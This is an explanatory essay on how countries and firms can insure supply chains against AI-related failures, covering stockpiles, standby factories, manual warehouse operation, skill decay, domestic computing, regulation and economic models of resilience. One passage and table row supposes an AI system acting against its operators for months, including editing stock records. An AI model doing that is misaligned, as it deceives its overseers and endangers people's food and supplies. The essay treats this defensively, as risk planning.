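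### The Pentagon's plan to store minerals

The US defence department is building a reserve for conditions closer to those of an AI-driven supply failure. On 30 September 2026 it set up FORTRESS America, a programme to store enough fuel, munitions and critical minerals at home to keep fighting a major war even if cyber-attacks and sabotage knocked out American factories and power grids. It also wants major bases to plan for 90 days without the grid. Lin (2026), in *'On par with what the DoD pursued during the Cold War'*, explains why the minerals may be the hardest part.

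American industry needed about 48,000 tonnes of the most common type of rare-earth magnet in 2025, and domestic sources supplied 300. American companies expect to have capacity for 5,000 tonnes a year by the end of 2026. If all of that went into storage, saving one year's supply would take nearly ten years. China could fill the reserve much faster, but it has repeatedly tightened its export controls. American companies are already short of magnets, so any that the Pentagon buys now may leave a factory without enough. Ford stopped one of its Chicago factories for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of rare-earth parts.

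Tungsten is a very hard metal used in ammunition and cutting tools. Nobody has mined it commercially in the United States since 2015, when cheap imports undercut the last domestic producers. Lin expects even a $2 billion deal to take years to fill the stockpiles.

Cost is a smaller obstacle to stockpiling than timing, because a reserve must be filled before the shortage starts. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that the defence department would need $18.5 billion to make up its shortfall of strategic materials in 2023. That is a one-time cost of about $55 per American. If interest and storage cost 5 percent a year, the annual premium would be less than $3 per person.

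### Standby factories and capacity contracts

The cost of a stockpile rises with every day of supply it holds. A standby factory costs about the same whether an emergency lasts a month or a year, but it needs time to start, so it still requires some stock to cover the wait. It is cheaper than stock alone when

*length of emergency > start-up time + (yearly cost of the factory ÷ yearly cost of storing one day's supply)*

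Suppose a country would need 10 million masks a day. Masks cost 10 cents each, and storing one for a year costs a quarter of its price, so a day's supply costs $250,000 a year to hold. A standby factory costs $20 million a year and takes 30 days to start.

| Length of emergency | Stock only, yearly cost | Factory plus 30 days of stock, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $7.5m | – |
| 60 days | $15m | $27.5m |
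| 110 days | $27.5m | $27.5m |
| 180 days | $45m | $27.5m |
| 365 days | $91m | $27.5m |

A standby factory is cheaper than a stockpile if the emergency lasts more than 110 days. That figure comes from invented numbers, but in general, stockpiles suit goods that are cheap and keep well, and standby factories suit long emergencies.

Standby capacity can also provide things that nobody can store yet, such as a vaccine for a disease that hasn't appeared. In 2023 the European Union agreed to pay up to €160 million a year, or about 36 cents per resident, to keep factories ready to make 325 million vaccine doses annually.

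A contract to produce goods is less certain than a stockpile of them. The US government paid for years to keep a plant in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. In 2021 its workers contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine, and congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses had to be destroyed because of quality problems at the plant. Staff who seldom make a product may not make it well, so a standby factory probably needs regular practice runs, which add to the premium.

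Finland's standby energy capacity includes the Meri-Pori coal plant and the *Exemplar*, a ship that turns liquefied gas back into gas for pipelines, according to a National Emergency Supply Agency (2025) presentation. The ship's ten-year lease costs about €460 million, or around €8 per Finn a year. The ship also handles ordinary imports, which help pay for it, so the lease isn't purely insurance. For ethanol, which goes into disinfectant, Switzerland relies on stocks rather than a standby plant of this kind. It pays companies directly to hold the stocks under supply contracts, because one firm dominates the market and a general rule for all companies would create a lot of paperwork.

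The Hormuz crisis also put the oil market's traditional standby capacity out of reach, because oil from the spare wells had to leave through the same strait. Saudi Arabia could pump 12.1 million barrels a day but produced only 8.2 million in July, and the IEA counted none of the difference as effective spare capacity. The whole OPEC+ group could add just 1.1 million barrels a day.

### Sharing reserves with allies

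Countries that rarely have emergencies at the same time can save money by sharing one reserve. Suppose each of five allies has a 4 percent chance per year of needing 90 days of supply. If the emergencies are independent, two or more countries will need it in the same year only 1.5 percent of the time. One shared 90-day reserve would then protect them almost as well as five separate ones, at a fifth of the price. But if one failure hits all five at once, the shared reserve gives each country only 18 days of supply.

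The IEA's oil stocks are already partly pooled because oil trades on a world market. When Japan releases oil, prices also fall in Germany, and even in countries that hold no reserve. Pooling goods such as insulin or spare parts requires an explicit agreement about who sends what to whom.

In *Build the Supply Chain Alliance Before the Next Crisis*, Zhou and Hafeez (2026) propose that the United States sign enforceable treaties with individual partners, each promising set quantities of particular goods in an emergency. For example, Australia might supply minerals, and Canada might supply gas and electricity. Governments would help pay for spare capacity in their own countries, and companies with guaranteed access would contribute through long-term purchases. Countries that pay for more capacity and hold larger reserves would get more help when they run short. An existing agreement among Indo-Pacific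 countries covers information, stress tests and requests for help, but doesn't guarantee supplies.

The pact could be much cheaper than national self-sufficiency, but the proposal includes no estimate of its total cost, and the pact depends on governments keeping their promises during shortages at home. The pandemic's export bans are a bad precedent, as is President Trump's warning in October 2026 that the United States might ban diesel exports unless its G7 partners put more of their own fuel on the market. The partners then agreed to release 100 million barrels. Zhou and Hafeez want Congress to approve and fund the pact. They accept that this would make American promises more durable but would not guarantee them.

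They also recognise that one crisis might hit several members, and they suggest that each country keep an agreed minimum and then share the rest in a fixed order. That is sensible for a chip shortage caused by a war over Taiwan. But if AI systems that all the members use failed, every country might have nothing above its minimum to share.

### When stocks run out or can't move

A 90-day reserve covers a quarter of a year-long failure and 8 percent of a three-year one. If it is rationed at half the normal rate, it lasts 180 days. For food, a natural target is enough to last until the next harvest, when the country may be able to feed itself again. Switzerland has considered setting its food stocks on this basis, to cover smaller rations for up to 12 months instead of normal demand for three or four. This only works if farmers have fuel, seed and fertiliser at planting time, and Switzerland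 stores some of all three.

A shorter failure can also make a full warehouse useless if nobody can find out what is in it, release the goods or send a truck. The Swiss report on stockpiling says distribution depends on working roads and railways, and managing the stocks depends on computer services. Its transport plans include letting trucks run on Sundays and at night, relaxing limits on drivers' hours and using manual customs declarations. It says keeping spare vehicles and equipment for a crisis would be disproportionate.

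Those plans suit a shortage of drivers or a blocked rail line, but longer driving hours would help little if the software that assigns loads and routes stopped working. The way Switzerland and Finland keep their systems cheap may even add to this risk. Both countries rotate their stocks through ordinary commercial channels, so the emergency goods may sit in the same warehouses and be tracked in the same databases as everything else.

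If a 90-day stock is intact but trucks can deliver only a fifth of normal needs during the first two weeks, people receive less than three days' worth of goods in that time. Storing some of the stock closer to them would get them more, whereas doubling it would not. Several small stores cost more to run than one large depot, but a town can distribute goods from a local store using handcarts and a paper list.

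## Would local production keep working if the AI systems failed?

A nearby factory helps in an AI failure only if it is still running. An outage can stop both a town's own dairy and one 500 km away if they take orders through the same cloud service. Local production therefore carries basis risk as insurance, because it may fail in the same outage it is meant to protect against. In the pandemic, lockdowns closed home and foreign suppliers together. In an AI failure, the common cause would be a model, cloud, login service or power grid that both depend on.

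*value of a local plant = its value if it never stopped × share of stoppages elsewhere that leave it running*

If systems that both dairies rely on cause three out of four stoppages at the distant dairy, the local one can serve as a backup in only one stoppage out of four, so its value as insurance is a quarter of what it seems to be.

Logins are an easy dependency to overlook. Gibson (2026) reports in *Overreliance on digital ID platforms can disrupt supply chains* that Coca-Cola and the drinks company Diageo both control access to product formulas and retail data through shared login platforms such as Microsoft Entra. A handful of providers handle most such logins for consumer companies, so a failure at one provider could lock out staff at rival factories on the same morning, even if the factories use different suppliers.

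Removing one dependency does little. Suppose the dairy needs power, water, a login, ordering software, raw milk and trucks, and each has an 80 percent chance of remaining available when the AI systems fail, independently of the others. The dairy then has a 26 percent chance of having all six. Its own generator raises that to 33 percent, and adding its own login and ordering software raises it to 51 percent. If the six always fail together, the dairy has an 80 percent chance of continuing to run, and a generator alone adds nothing.

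### Which measure works against which failure?

The ratings below are judgements based on how each failure works, since nobody has tested most of these combinations.

| Failure | Local production | Several foreign suppliers | Stocks | Fallback operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | Partial | Partial | Good | Good |
| Runaway ordering | Partial | Poor | Partial | Good |
| Attack on the home power grid | Poor | Partial | Good | Partial |
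| Halted trade | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| AI acting against its operators | Partial | Partial | Partial | Good |

Most provider outages end within hours or days, so stocks will outlast them if staff can find the goods and open the doors. Fallback operation lets staff move the goods again. Local plants and foreign suppliers help only if they use a different provider from the one that failed, and a buyer whose own ordering system is down may not be able to reach them.

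Runaway ordering needs different remedies. If staff go back to shipping last week's quantities, they immediately stop adding to the bullwhip effect. Local production shortens delivery times, which gives shops less reason to order extra, but local makers still receive the inflated orders. A stockpile absorbs a small swing in orders, but refilling it adds to the next swing. Using several foreign suppliers can make the problem worse, because an AI agent that predicts a shortage may place the full order with each supplier and later cancel most of those orders.

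If attackers take down the home grid, domestic factories stop unless they have their own power. Foreign factories can still send goods by ship, though someone has to unload them. Tinned food and flour stored near people are the best protection, while frozen food soon spoils without power. Staff can work from paper lists during a power cut, but pumps and cold stores need a generator and fuel, so fallback operation without them is only a partial answer.

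Local production is clearly suited to only one failure, a halt in trade, and only if its inputs are local too. Stocks also work until they run out. Foreign suppliers can't deliver when trade stops, and being able to work without AI doesn't replace a missing input such as a vitamin.

An AI system that acts against its operators might cause trouble for months. Stocks would then only delay shortages, and other factories would help only if the same system didn't control them. Fallback operation works if the AI can't reach it. If the system can edit the stock records, the list printed last night may already be wrong, and people will have to count the stock by hand. Short-lived permissions can limit the damage. Gibson reports that IBM's login product gives AI agents temporary, narrow access instead of permanent access. But an agent that is working properly will also stop if the login service is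 down when its permission expires.

### Running a food warehouse by hand

Fallback operation does well in the table, but many firms have only a written plan for it. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper about financial firms, Shelby (2026) argues that a manual fallback counts only if it has enough staff who can still do the job without AI and who practise often. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" if a firm has let the manual process deteriorate.

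Consider a warehouse whose 200 workers supply 100 supermarkets with about 500,000 customers. Without its software, it could work like this:

1. Every evening, before anything has gone wrong, a manager prints the location of each product, the amounts each shop received a week earlier, and the drivers' routes and phone numbers.
2. When the software fails, managers cut the range to a few hundred staple products and send each shop last week's amounts, so nobody needs a forecast.
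3. Workers fetch cases from paper lists and write what they take on a card at each shelf. Supervisors run the doors, conveyors and cold stores from manual controls, and use metal keys in place of electronic badges.
4. Drivers follow the printed routes and bring back a slip from each shop listing what is running low. Managers use the slips to plan the next day's loads.
5. Shops take cash or offline card payments.

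If this moves 40 percent of the usual number of cases, it could feed the customers as long as the trucks carry rice, tinned food and milk instead of soft drinks and crisps.

The warehouse could practise for half a day every quarter, or two days a year. At 40 percent of normal output, it would fall behind by 1.2 days' work. Making that up in overtime at £225 per worker per day would cost £54,000. With another £50,000 a year for a generator, fuel, radios and printing, the annual premium would be £104,000, or about 21p per customer. These are round, invented figures, but even five times that premium would be only about £1 per customer.

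Workers couldn't run some warehouses by hand, because the robots there lift bins out of a dense grid that has no aisles to walk down. The owner could keep a smaller conventional warehouse in use, but that would cost far more than a practice drill.

Managers also have to recognise the failure. Shelby points out that an AI system can keep answering on time and in the right format while its answers get steadily worse, so outage monitors don't detect the problem. The warehouse needs a simple rule, such as doing a manual check whenever a day's orders are 50 percent above or below those a week earlier, though this could still miss a slow drift.

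Sweden has dealt with much of the payment problem. Since 1 July 2026, most adults with cards from seven participating banks can buy food, medicine and fuel during a communications failure of up to a week. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains that the customer inserts a physical card and enters a PIN, and the chip approves the purchase up to a certain amount. The terminal stores the payment and sends it on when the connection returns. The central bank's press release, *Offline card payments* (2026), says that fuel purchases are limited to staffed petrol stations and announces a study of whether Swish, a Swedish payment service, could also work offline. The terminals still need electricity, and the usual checks with the bank have to wait.

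### How quickly do people lose the skill?

Staff who follow a screen all year will have forgotten part of the paper system when they need it. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People who stopped using such a skill lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after 13 months. At that rate, workers who drilled every three months would keep about three-quarters or more of their gain in accuracy, while those who drilled once a year would lose most of it between drills.

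How quickly people lose a skill depends on the task. A year after training in microsurgery, novices kept about 76 percent of their gain in speed and 68 percent of their reduction in errors, according to *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*. Reading a paper list is easier than microsurgery, so the warehouse skills most at risk are probably those of the planners, who decide which shops go short and which loads fit together.

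Evidence from people who work alongside AI is more mixed. The best-known case concerns doctors who use software that marks suspicious spots as they search the bowel for growths that may become cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found such growths in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations before the software was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. But some other measures of the doctors' performance did not clearly fall, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection.

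A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The experienced doctors found at least one sizeable growth in 28.3 percent of patients before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both studies are small. The doctors in both also carried out every examination themselves, whereas a planner who leaves all the ordering to an agent gets no such practice.

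People may also try less hard after losing AI help. In a reading test described in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people whose AI help had just ended solved 76 percent of the last three problems, compared with 89 percent for people who had never had it, and they skipped more of those problems. People don't lose the ability to read during a test, so lower persistence probably explains part of the gap.

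The closest match to a firm that loses its software may be an accounting department. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company that dropped a program in 2015 after using it for more than a decade to calculate depreciation on its assets. The accountants didn't know everything the program had done, and they left out one required step for two years, noticing only when the balance sheet didn't add up. One of them had never learned the manual method.

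They recovered by copying the old program's forms into spreadsheets, checking new results against old ones, taking courses and paying the program's maker for advice. Much of that help might be unavailable in a general failure. The evidence comes from one firm and mainly from three people, but it supports the cheap precaution of writing down every task the software does while it still works. Waiting for staff to notice the problem may not be enough. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by the same group, found that both workers and managers may be unaware of the lost skill.

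Better AI makes practice harder to justify. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which keeping workers involved lowers output today, because the AI does the job better, but preserves their skill for when the AI fails. As failures become rarer, preserving that skill becomes a weaker reason to accept the lost output. Workers in the model can learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails. In a very reliable warehouse, a drill lets staff practice handling a failure they would otherwise never see.

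### What would AI run at home add?

A firm can also protect itself by keeping some AI under local control. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer with enough memory for mid-sized AI models, went on sale in October 2025 for $3,999. Buying two, in case one breaks, would cost the warehouse about $2,000 a year over four years. A technician who spent a day a week maintaining them could cost five times as much.

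For a narrow job, the firm may lose little by using a small model. In the Beer Game experiments, Qwen-3 4B, which would run on such a machine, managed orders at lower cost than OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. A local copy also keeps working when the provider is down, and a faulty update can't affect it until somebody installs it. But it has the same flaws as every other copy of the model, so warehouses with private copies could still all over-order at the same time.

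Keeping a second AI provider as a backup costs little, since firms mostly pay for what they use, although engineers have to connect and test it. The backup won't help in a cloud failure if both providers rent computers from the same cloud company. The firm should also check that its staff don't rely on the same login for both.

Governments are spending much larger sums on domestic computing. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in July 2025, cost £225 million, or a little over £3 per resident. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia's €1 billion AI data centre in Munich, which opened in early 2026, cost about €12 per German resident. The European Commission's planned €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, announced in 2025, comes to about €44 per EU resident. These figures exclude electricity and staff.

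The first two run on Nvidia chips, which the American company designs and Taiwanese factories make. This is less of a weakness than relying on imported gas, because installed chips keep working for perhaps five years after trade stops. They may stop sooner if their software needs regular permission from a foreign server. A national computer can take over a warehouse's orders only if engineers have already installed and tested the software on it. Isambard-AI serves researchers, so it is not a fallback for supermarkets.

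Relying on weaker domestic AI could cost a country more than all this hardware. If progress in AI raises a country's output by 1 percent a year, and its domestic systems are a year behind the best foreign ones, relying on the domestic systems costs about 1 percent of income for as long as the gap lasts. For Germany that is roughly €500 per person a year, compared with about €2.40 per person a year for the Munich centre if its cost is spread over five years. A country can avoid most of this loss by using the best foreign AI in normal times and keeping the domestic system on standby.

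Self-sufficiency in ordinary office software may not cost extra. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft products with open-source ones. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off cost of €9 million that year. Those figures leave out the time staff spend learning the new programs.

### What would the land produce without industry?

If an attack destroyed power grids around the world, local farms would lose fuel and fertiliser as well as software. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated the effect on harvests. They modelled how yields of four major crops vary worldwide with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil, and then removed the industrial inputs from the model in two stages.

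In the first year, electric and diesel irrigation pumps stop. Farmers use up the remaining fertiliser, about an eighth of the normal amount. Tractors keep running, because the world has about a third more diesel in storage than farms use in a year. From the second year there is no fuel, manufactured fertiliser or pesticide. By then people have eaten most of the livestock, but they have kept the cattle that pull ploughs.

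| Crop | Loss of yield, first year | Loss of yield, after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yield losses could reach 75 percent in the most industrialised farming areas, including Central Europe. Today, 300 square metres of good British wheat land could feed one person. The same person would need about 580 square metres with the average 48 percent loss, and 1,200 with a 75 percent loss. A town of 10,000 would therefore need between 580 and 1,200 hectares instead of 300. Moersdorf and colleagues assume one draft animal for every five hectares, so the town would need at least 115 cattle trained to pull a plough, and it probably has none.

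The real losses would probably be larger than the study estimates. It leaves out seed supply, and many farmers buy new seed every year, especially for maize. It also assumes that factories or workshops can make enough hand tools and that farmers know how to use them. An earlier estimate based on pre-industrial farming put the loss at 60 percent. The statistical model also has faults, such as the result that rice grows better without pesticides.

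African yields fall by only about 26 percent on average, because many farms there use few industrial inputs, but these farms also harvest less in normal years. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* also finds larger losses where yields are normally high. A rich country that switched to low-input farming as insurance would therefore lose some of its harvest every year to avoid a larger loss in a very rare disaster. Storing fuel, seed and fertiliser for one extra season looks much cheaper, and would give people time to make tools and train animals.

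Most AI failures would be far milder than this. If trade stopped but the country still had power and fuel, tractors and pumps would keep working, and wheat farmers would mainly lack fertiliser. If only the software failed, farms could lose very little until they needed a delivery or a spare part.

### What do the rules require?

Banks already have to prepare for failures of their technology suppliers. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to record their technology contracts, report serious incidents, test their systems and plan how to leave a supplier that supports an important function. AI systems that support a financial service fall under the same rules. In November 2025, European regulators named 19 technology suppliers as critical and placed them under direct oversight.

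British rules require a bank to identify the important services it provides to customers, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. Shelby would add a limit on wrong answers, because an AI system can do harm even while it is available.

Since 13 July 2026, British regulators have also overseen Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, because a failure at one could hit many financial firms at once (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). These companies must follow six fundamental rules (Pinsent Masons, *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*). A parliamentary committee had asked the government to also designate the major AI providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison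 Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The first list includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

The British oversight covers only the services that the four companies provide to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. A supermarket may benefit if Amazon makes a data centre more reliable for banks, but these rules don't require anyone to find out how long the supermarket could manage without that data centre.

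Food and logistics have weaker rules. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires larger food producers and wholesalers, along with many transport firms, to have backups and plans to keep operating. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for putting it into national law. Britain's equivalent rules from 2018 cover transport, energy, health and drinking water but not food. The bill to update them, as introduced in November 2025, added data centres and IT service companies but still left out food.

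A short food rule, modelled on the rules for banks, could require each large warehouse to list its staple goods, state how many days its shops can go without a delivery, and show every quarter that it can ship those goods with the software switched off.

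## Will firms pay for enough protection on their own?

Rules like that would be unnecessary if firms already had enough reason to prepare. Many have some reason, because a firm that can still deliver in a shortage can charge high prices while its rivals have nothing to sell. A typical company has a disruption lasting a month or two every 3.7 years, according to McKinsey figures quoted in *Supply Chain Resilience: Should Policy Promote International Diversification or Reshoring?* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023). Over a decade, it can expect disruptions to cost 42 percent of one year's pre-tax profit, or about 4 percent of profit a year. That justifies some protection, but not a great deal.

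Suppose a yeast wholesaler can keep a second supplier on contract for £20,000 a year. Once every ten years, its usual supplier fails for a month and yeast runs short everywhere. With the second supplier, the wholesaler would make £300,000 that month instead of nothing. The contract is worth £30,000 a year on average, more than it costs, so the wholesaler signs it and its bakery customers get their yeast.

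If a price cap cut the month's profit to £150,000, the contract would be worth only £15,000 a year and the wholesaler would drop it. Merely expecting a cap is enough to have this effect, just as it leads oil traders to store less. Expecting a rescue also weakens the incentive to prepare. If the government would pay £150,000 to keep an unprepared wholesaler in business, the wholesaler would gain only £150,000 more by preparing. After the 2025 cyber-attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company pay its suppliers. The loan may well have protected sound small firms, but other large manufacturers now have some reason to expect the same help.

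Customers' losses matter too. If the bakeries would pay £200,000 more than the wholesaler charges rather than go without yeast, the contract is worth £50,000 a year to all of them together. It would be worth having at £40,000, but the wholesaler wouldn't buy it at that price. Penalties for late delivery can pass some of the bakeries' losses back to the wholesaler, but shoppers who can't buy bread have no contract that does the same for their losses.

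A firm also can't protect itself against a weakness it doesn't know about. General Motors has 856 direct suppliers, which have more than 18,000 suppliers of their own (Grossman, Helpman and Sabal, 2024, *Optimal Resilience in Multi-Tier Supply Chains*). After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota traced its supplies back ten levels and identified 400,000 items without finishing (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022, *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*).

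An AI failure could entirely remove the financial reward for preparing. If payment systems stop, a firm with a full warehouse may be unable to collect the high prices that were supposed to cover the cost of its stockpile.

### Can firms protect themselves too much?

Suppose one yeast wholesaler is already prepared for a shortage, and a second is deciding whether to sign a contract that costs £20,000 a year. The chance of a shortage is 10% a year. In a shortage the second wholesaler would make £220,000, mostly from customers it took from the first, so the contract brings it an average of £22,000 a year and it signs. But if its extra yeast is worth only £100,000 to everyone together, the contract brings the country an average of £10,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

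Economists call this business stealing, and it is why Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier doubt that governments should always encourage more protection. In their model, each firm turns one essential input into its own distinctive product. It can buy the input at home, abroad or both. Foreign suppliers are cheaper but riskier, and the firm pays a set-up cost for each supplier it uses. A single supplier can fail, or all the suppliers in a country can fail at once.

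Whether firms protect themselves too much depends on how shoppers respond to prices. In the standard textbook case, shoppers are equally sensitive to price at every price, and when a firm adds a second supplier, its customers gain exactly as much as its rivals lose. But firms still charge more than their products cost to make, so people buy too little. A subsidy for second suppliers helps by keeping more products on sale. The government has no reason to favour home or foreign suppliers.

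If shoppers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, which seems true of many consumer goods, business stealing outweighs the customers' gain. A government that could correct the high prices separately would then tax the use of second suppliers. In practice a government could hardly make that correction, because it would have to change with every disruption. Without it, the best policy in the simulations is a small tax when overall demand for these goods responds weakly to price and a small subsidy when it responds more strongly.

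The simulations also show when policy should favour one location over the other.

| Difference between home and foreign supply | Policy should lean towards |
|---|---|
| Foreign supply is riskier, at similar cost | Foreign suppliers |
| Foreign supply is cheaper, at similar risk | Home suppliers |
| Foreign supply is both riskier and cheaper | Either, depending on which difference matters more |

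The government should favour whichever source fewer firms choose, even if that source is riskier or more expensive, because firms have already reacted to those differences. If foreign suppliers are riskier and no cheaper, most firms buy at home. When home supply fails, very few firms have anything to sell and prices are very high, so an extra firm with a foreign supplier is especially valuable. If foreign suppliers are cheaper and equally safe, most firms buy abroad, and the same reasoning favours home supply.

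The model assumes that a 1 percent price rise cuts total demand by more than 1 percent. This isn't true of staple foods or essential medicines such as insulin, so the model is a less reliable guide to them than to goods like crisps. A tax on preparing to supply these essentials would be hard to defend.

### How sensible firms can end up near collapse

Elliott, Golub and Leduc reach a less comfortable conclusion about long supply chains. In their model, every firm needs several custom-made inputs and has a few possible suppliers of each. A delivery can fail because the link between two firms breaks or because the supplier itself can't produce. With two inputs and two possible suppliers of each, the share of firms that can produce at one step of the chain is

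*r = [1 − (1 − x × s)²]²*

where *x* is the chance that a link works and *s* is the share of firms that could produce one step earlier. Starting with raw materials that never fail, the formula gives these results.

| Chance that each link works | Firms producing after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
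| 80% | 74% | 42% | almost none |

In a long chain, a drop from 90 to 85 percent cuts production by about a tenth, and a further drop to 80 percent eliminates nearly all of it. For a very long chain, the collapse happens at about 84 percent.

In the model, firms have reasons to move towards this edge. Each firm spends on better contracts, checks and relationships only as far as its own profit justifies. If its suppliers are already reliable, it can save money by doing less, while its customers, and their customers, bear part of the extra risk. For a range of costs and profits, firms settle almost exactly at the edge. They may do so even if they expect a shock, as long as it isn't too likely, because no single firm can make the network safe.

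When a supply network is close to collapse, a small subsidy doesn't help much, because firms cut their own spending on protection by about as much as the government adds. The effect of a temporary subsidy doesn't last. Making the network safer takes large, permanent support or a lasting change in how firms produce. Bringing production home could help if it made the links in a long, complex supply chain more reliable, but it would do little for products with short chains.

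The two models reach different conclusions about whether firms underinvest mainly because Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier include only one stage of suppliers. In a longer chain, a reliable firm also protects everyone who buys from it, directly or indirectly, and Elliott and colleagues find that this benefit always outweighs business stealing. Grossman, Helpman and Sabal also study longer chains. They find that if the government can't correct the prices firms charge each other, subsidies for protection should be larger near the start of the chain, unless buyers have more bargaining power towards the end.

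No one knows how many real supply chains are near the point of sudden collapse. In the model, that collapse does not happen if firms can buy every input from whichever seller is still working, which is roughly what many French firms did in the pandemic. But the model is sensitive to shocks like an outage that makes every link slightly less reliable on the same day.

### Specialised parts and slow recovery

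A part made for one customer's product is usually worth more than a standard one and harder to replace. Ferrari and Pesaresi (2026), in *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains*, model this trade-off using electric cars as an example. A battery maker can design a battery that suits one kind of car very well or a plainer one that fits most cars. If a carmaker can't find a battery that fits, it stops production, and the makers of its tyres and cameras lose sales too. The battery maker ignores their losses, so it specialises too much. The economy produces more in normal times but takes longer to recover after a supplier fails.

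In one simulation, a manufacturer has a 54 percent chance each month of finding a suitable supplier for any given input. If it has lost three suppliers and must replace all of them in the same month to restart, its chance of restarting each month is 0.54³, or 16 percent, and it waits more than six months on average. Raising the chance for each input to 70 percent would cut the average wait to about three months.

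How easily firms can replace an input affects which input is the weakest. If an input fails in 10 percent of months but firms can replace it immediately nine times out of ten, it stops production in 1 percent of months. If another fails in only 3 percent of months but firms can replace it immediately just three times out of ten, it stops production in 2.1 percent. A study by Sanz, which Ferrari and Pesaresi cite, fits this reasoning. In the month after a flood hit a foreign supplier, American firms' shipments of specialised inputs fell by 73 percent, while shipments of generic inputs hardly changed.

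A planner would give up some output in normal times for a faster recovery. Under the model's ideal policy, the government taxes households and gives the money to manufacturers that are producing. Manufacturers can then pay more for inputs, so suppliers lose more when their product doesn't fit, and they design it to fit more buyers. Voters may not like this policy, and Ferrari and Pesaresi suggest common standards instead, such as the European Union's rule that phones must use the same type of charging socket. In their basic model, some limit on specialisation always helps when production needs several inputs, though a standard can't match the ideal policy. Stockpiles and second suppliers reduce the problem but don't remove it.

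AI could speed up recovery by finding new suppliers faster. McKinsey puts a typical search at about three months. But if replacements become easier to find, suppliers may specialise more, which would offset part of the gain.

### Does the same reasoning apply to AI providers?

Suppose the most reliable AI provider fails in 1 percent of years and the second most reliable in 2 percent, independently. Every firm chooses the first because that halves its own risk, so in 1 percent of years they all stop together. If half of them used the second provider, they would all stop together in only 0.02 percent of years, but the average firm would stop in 1.5 percent of years instead of 1 percent.

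Diversity is therefore worth having only if harm grows faster than the number of firms that stop. If twice as many stopped firms cause four times the harm, splitting them between the providers reduces average harm by about a quarter. It seems reasonable to assume that harm grows faster in this way for food, since a town copes much better when half its shops close than when they all do. But no firm has a reason to choose the weaker provider for its neighbours' sake. The provider also has limited reason to care about the harm, because cloud contracts usually compensate for an outage with a bill credit worth much less than a stopped factory loses.

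Researchers have modelled parts of this argument. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) covers farms that take fertiliser advice from the same model. A shared error makes them all use too much or too little fertiliser at once, and the cost grows with the square of the total error. The paper calibrates its results with nine types of model and five Moroccan cereal-growing systems. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a financial model by Meng and Chen in which firms choose whether to adopt AI, and the shared risk grows faster than the proportion of firms that adopt it.

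*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market, the closest experiment to a supply chain. Fifty AI agents, acting as shippers, choose among twenty trucking companies every day for thirty days. On the first day, up to 76 percent of requests went to the same company, which couldn't carry them all. Its price rose and some agents moved to other companies, so the crowding partly corrected itself. Mixing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no clear effect. Showing each company's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains.

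More providers may not mean more independence in finance either. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies made errors that were more alike than those of two weak models from the same company. These results concern bad decisions rather than outages, and a second provider with its own data centres could still keep a firm running through an outage at the first.

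Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a quick comparison with a single-crop field doesn't prove that sharing an algorithm is bad. Their main concern is unfair decisions about people, such as one system rejecting the same person everywhere, and they doubt that sharing makes this more likely. Their warning about the crop analogy applies here too, because a shared model that is much better than the alternatives can be worth its extra risk.

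None of these papers models manufacturers that choose an AI provider, decide whether to pay for a fallback, and lose physical output when the provider fails. The argument about these manufacturers relies on an analogy with the supply-chain models. The analogy is plausible, but a government can't use it to work out how many firms should use each provider.

### Protection sold as security

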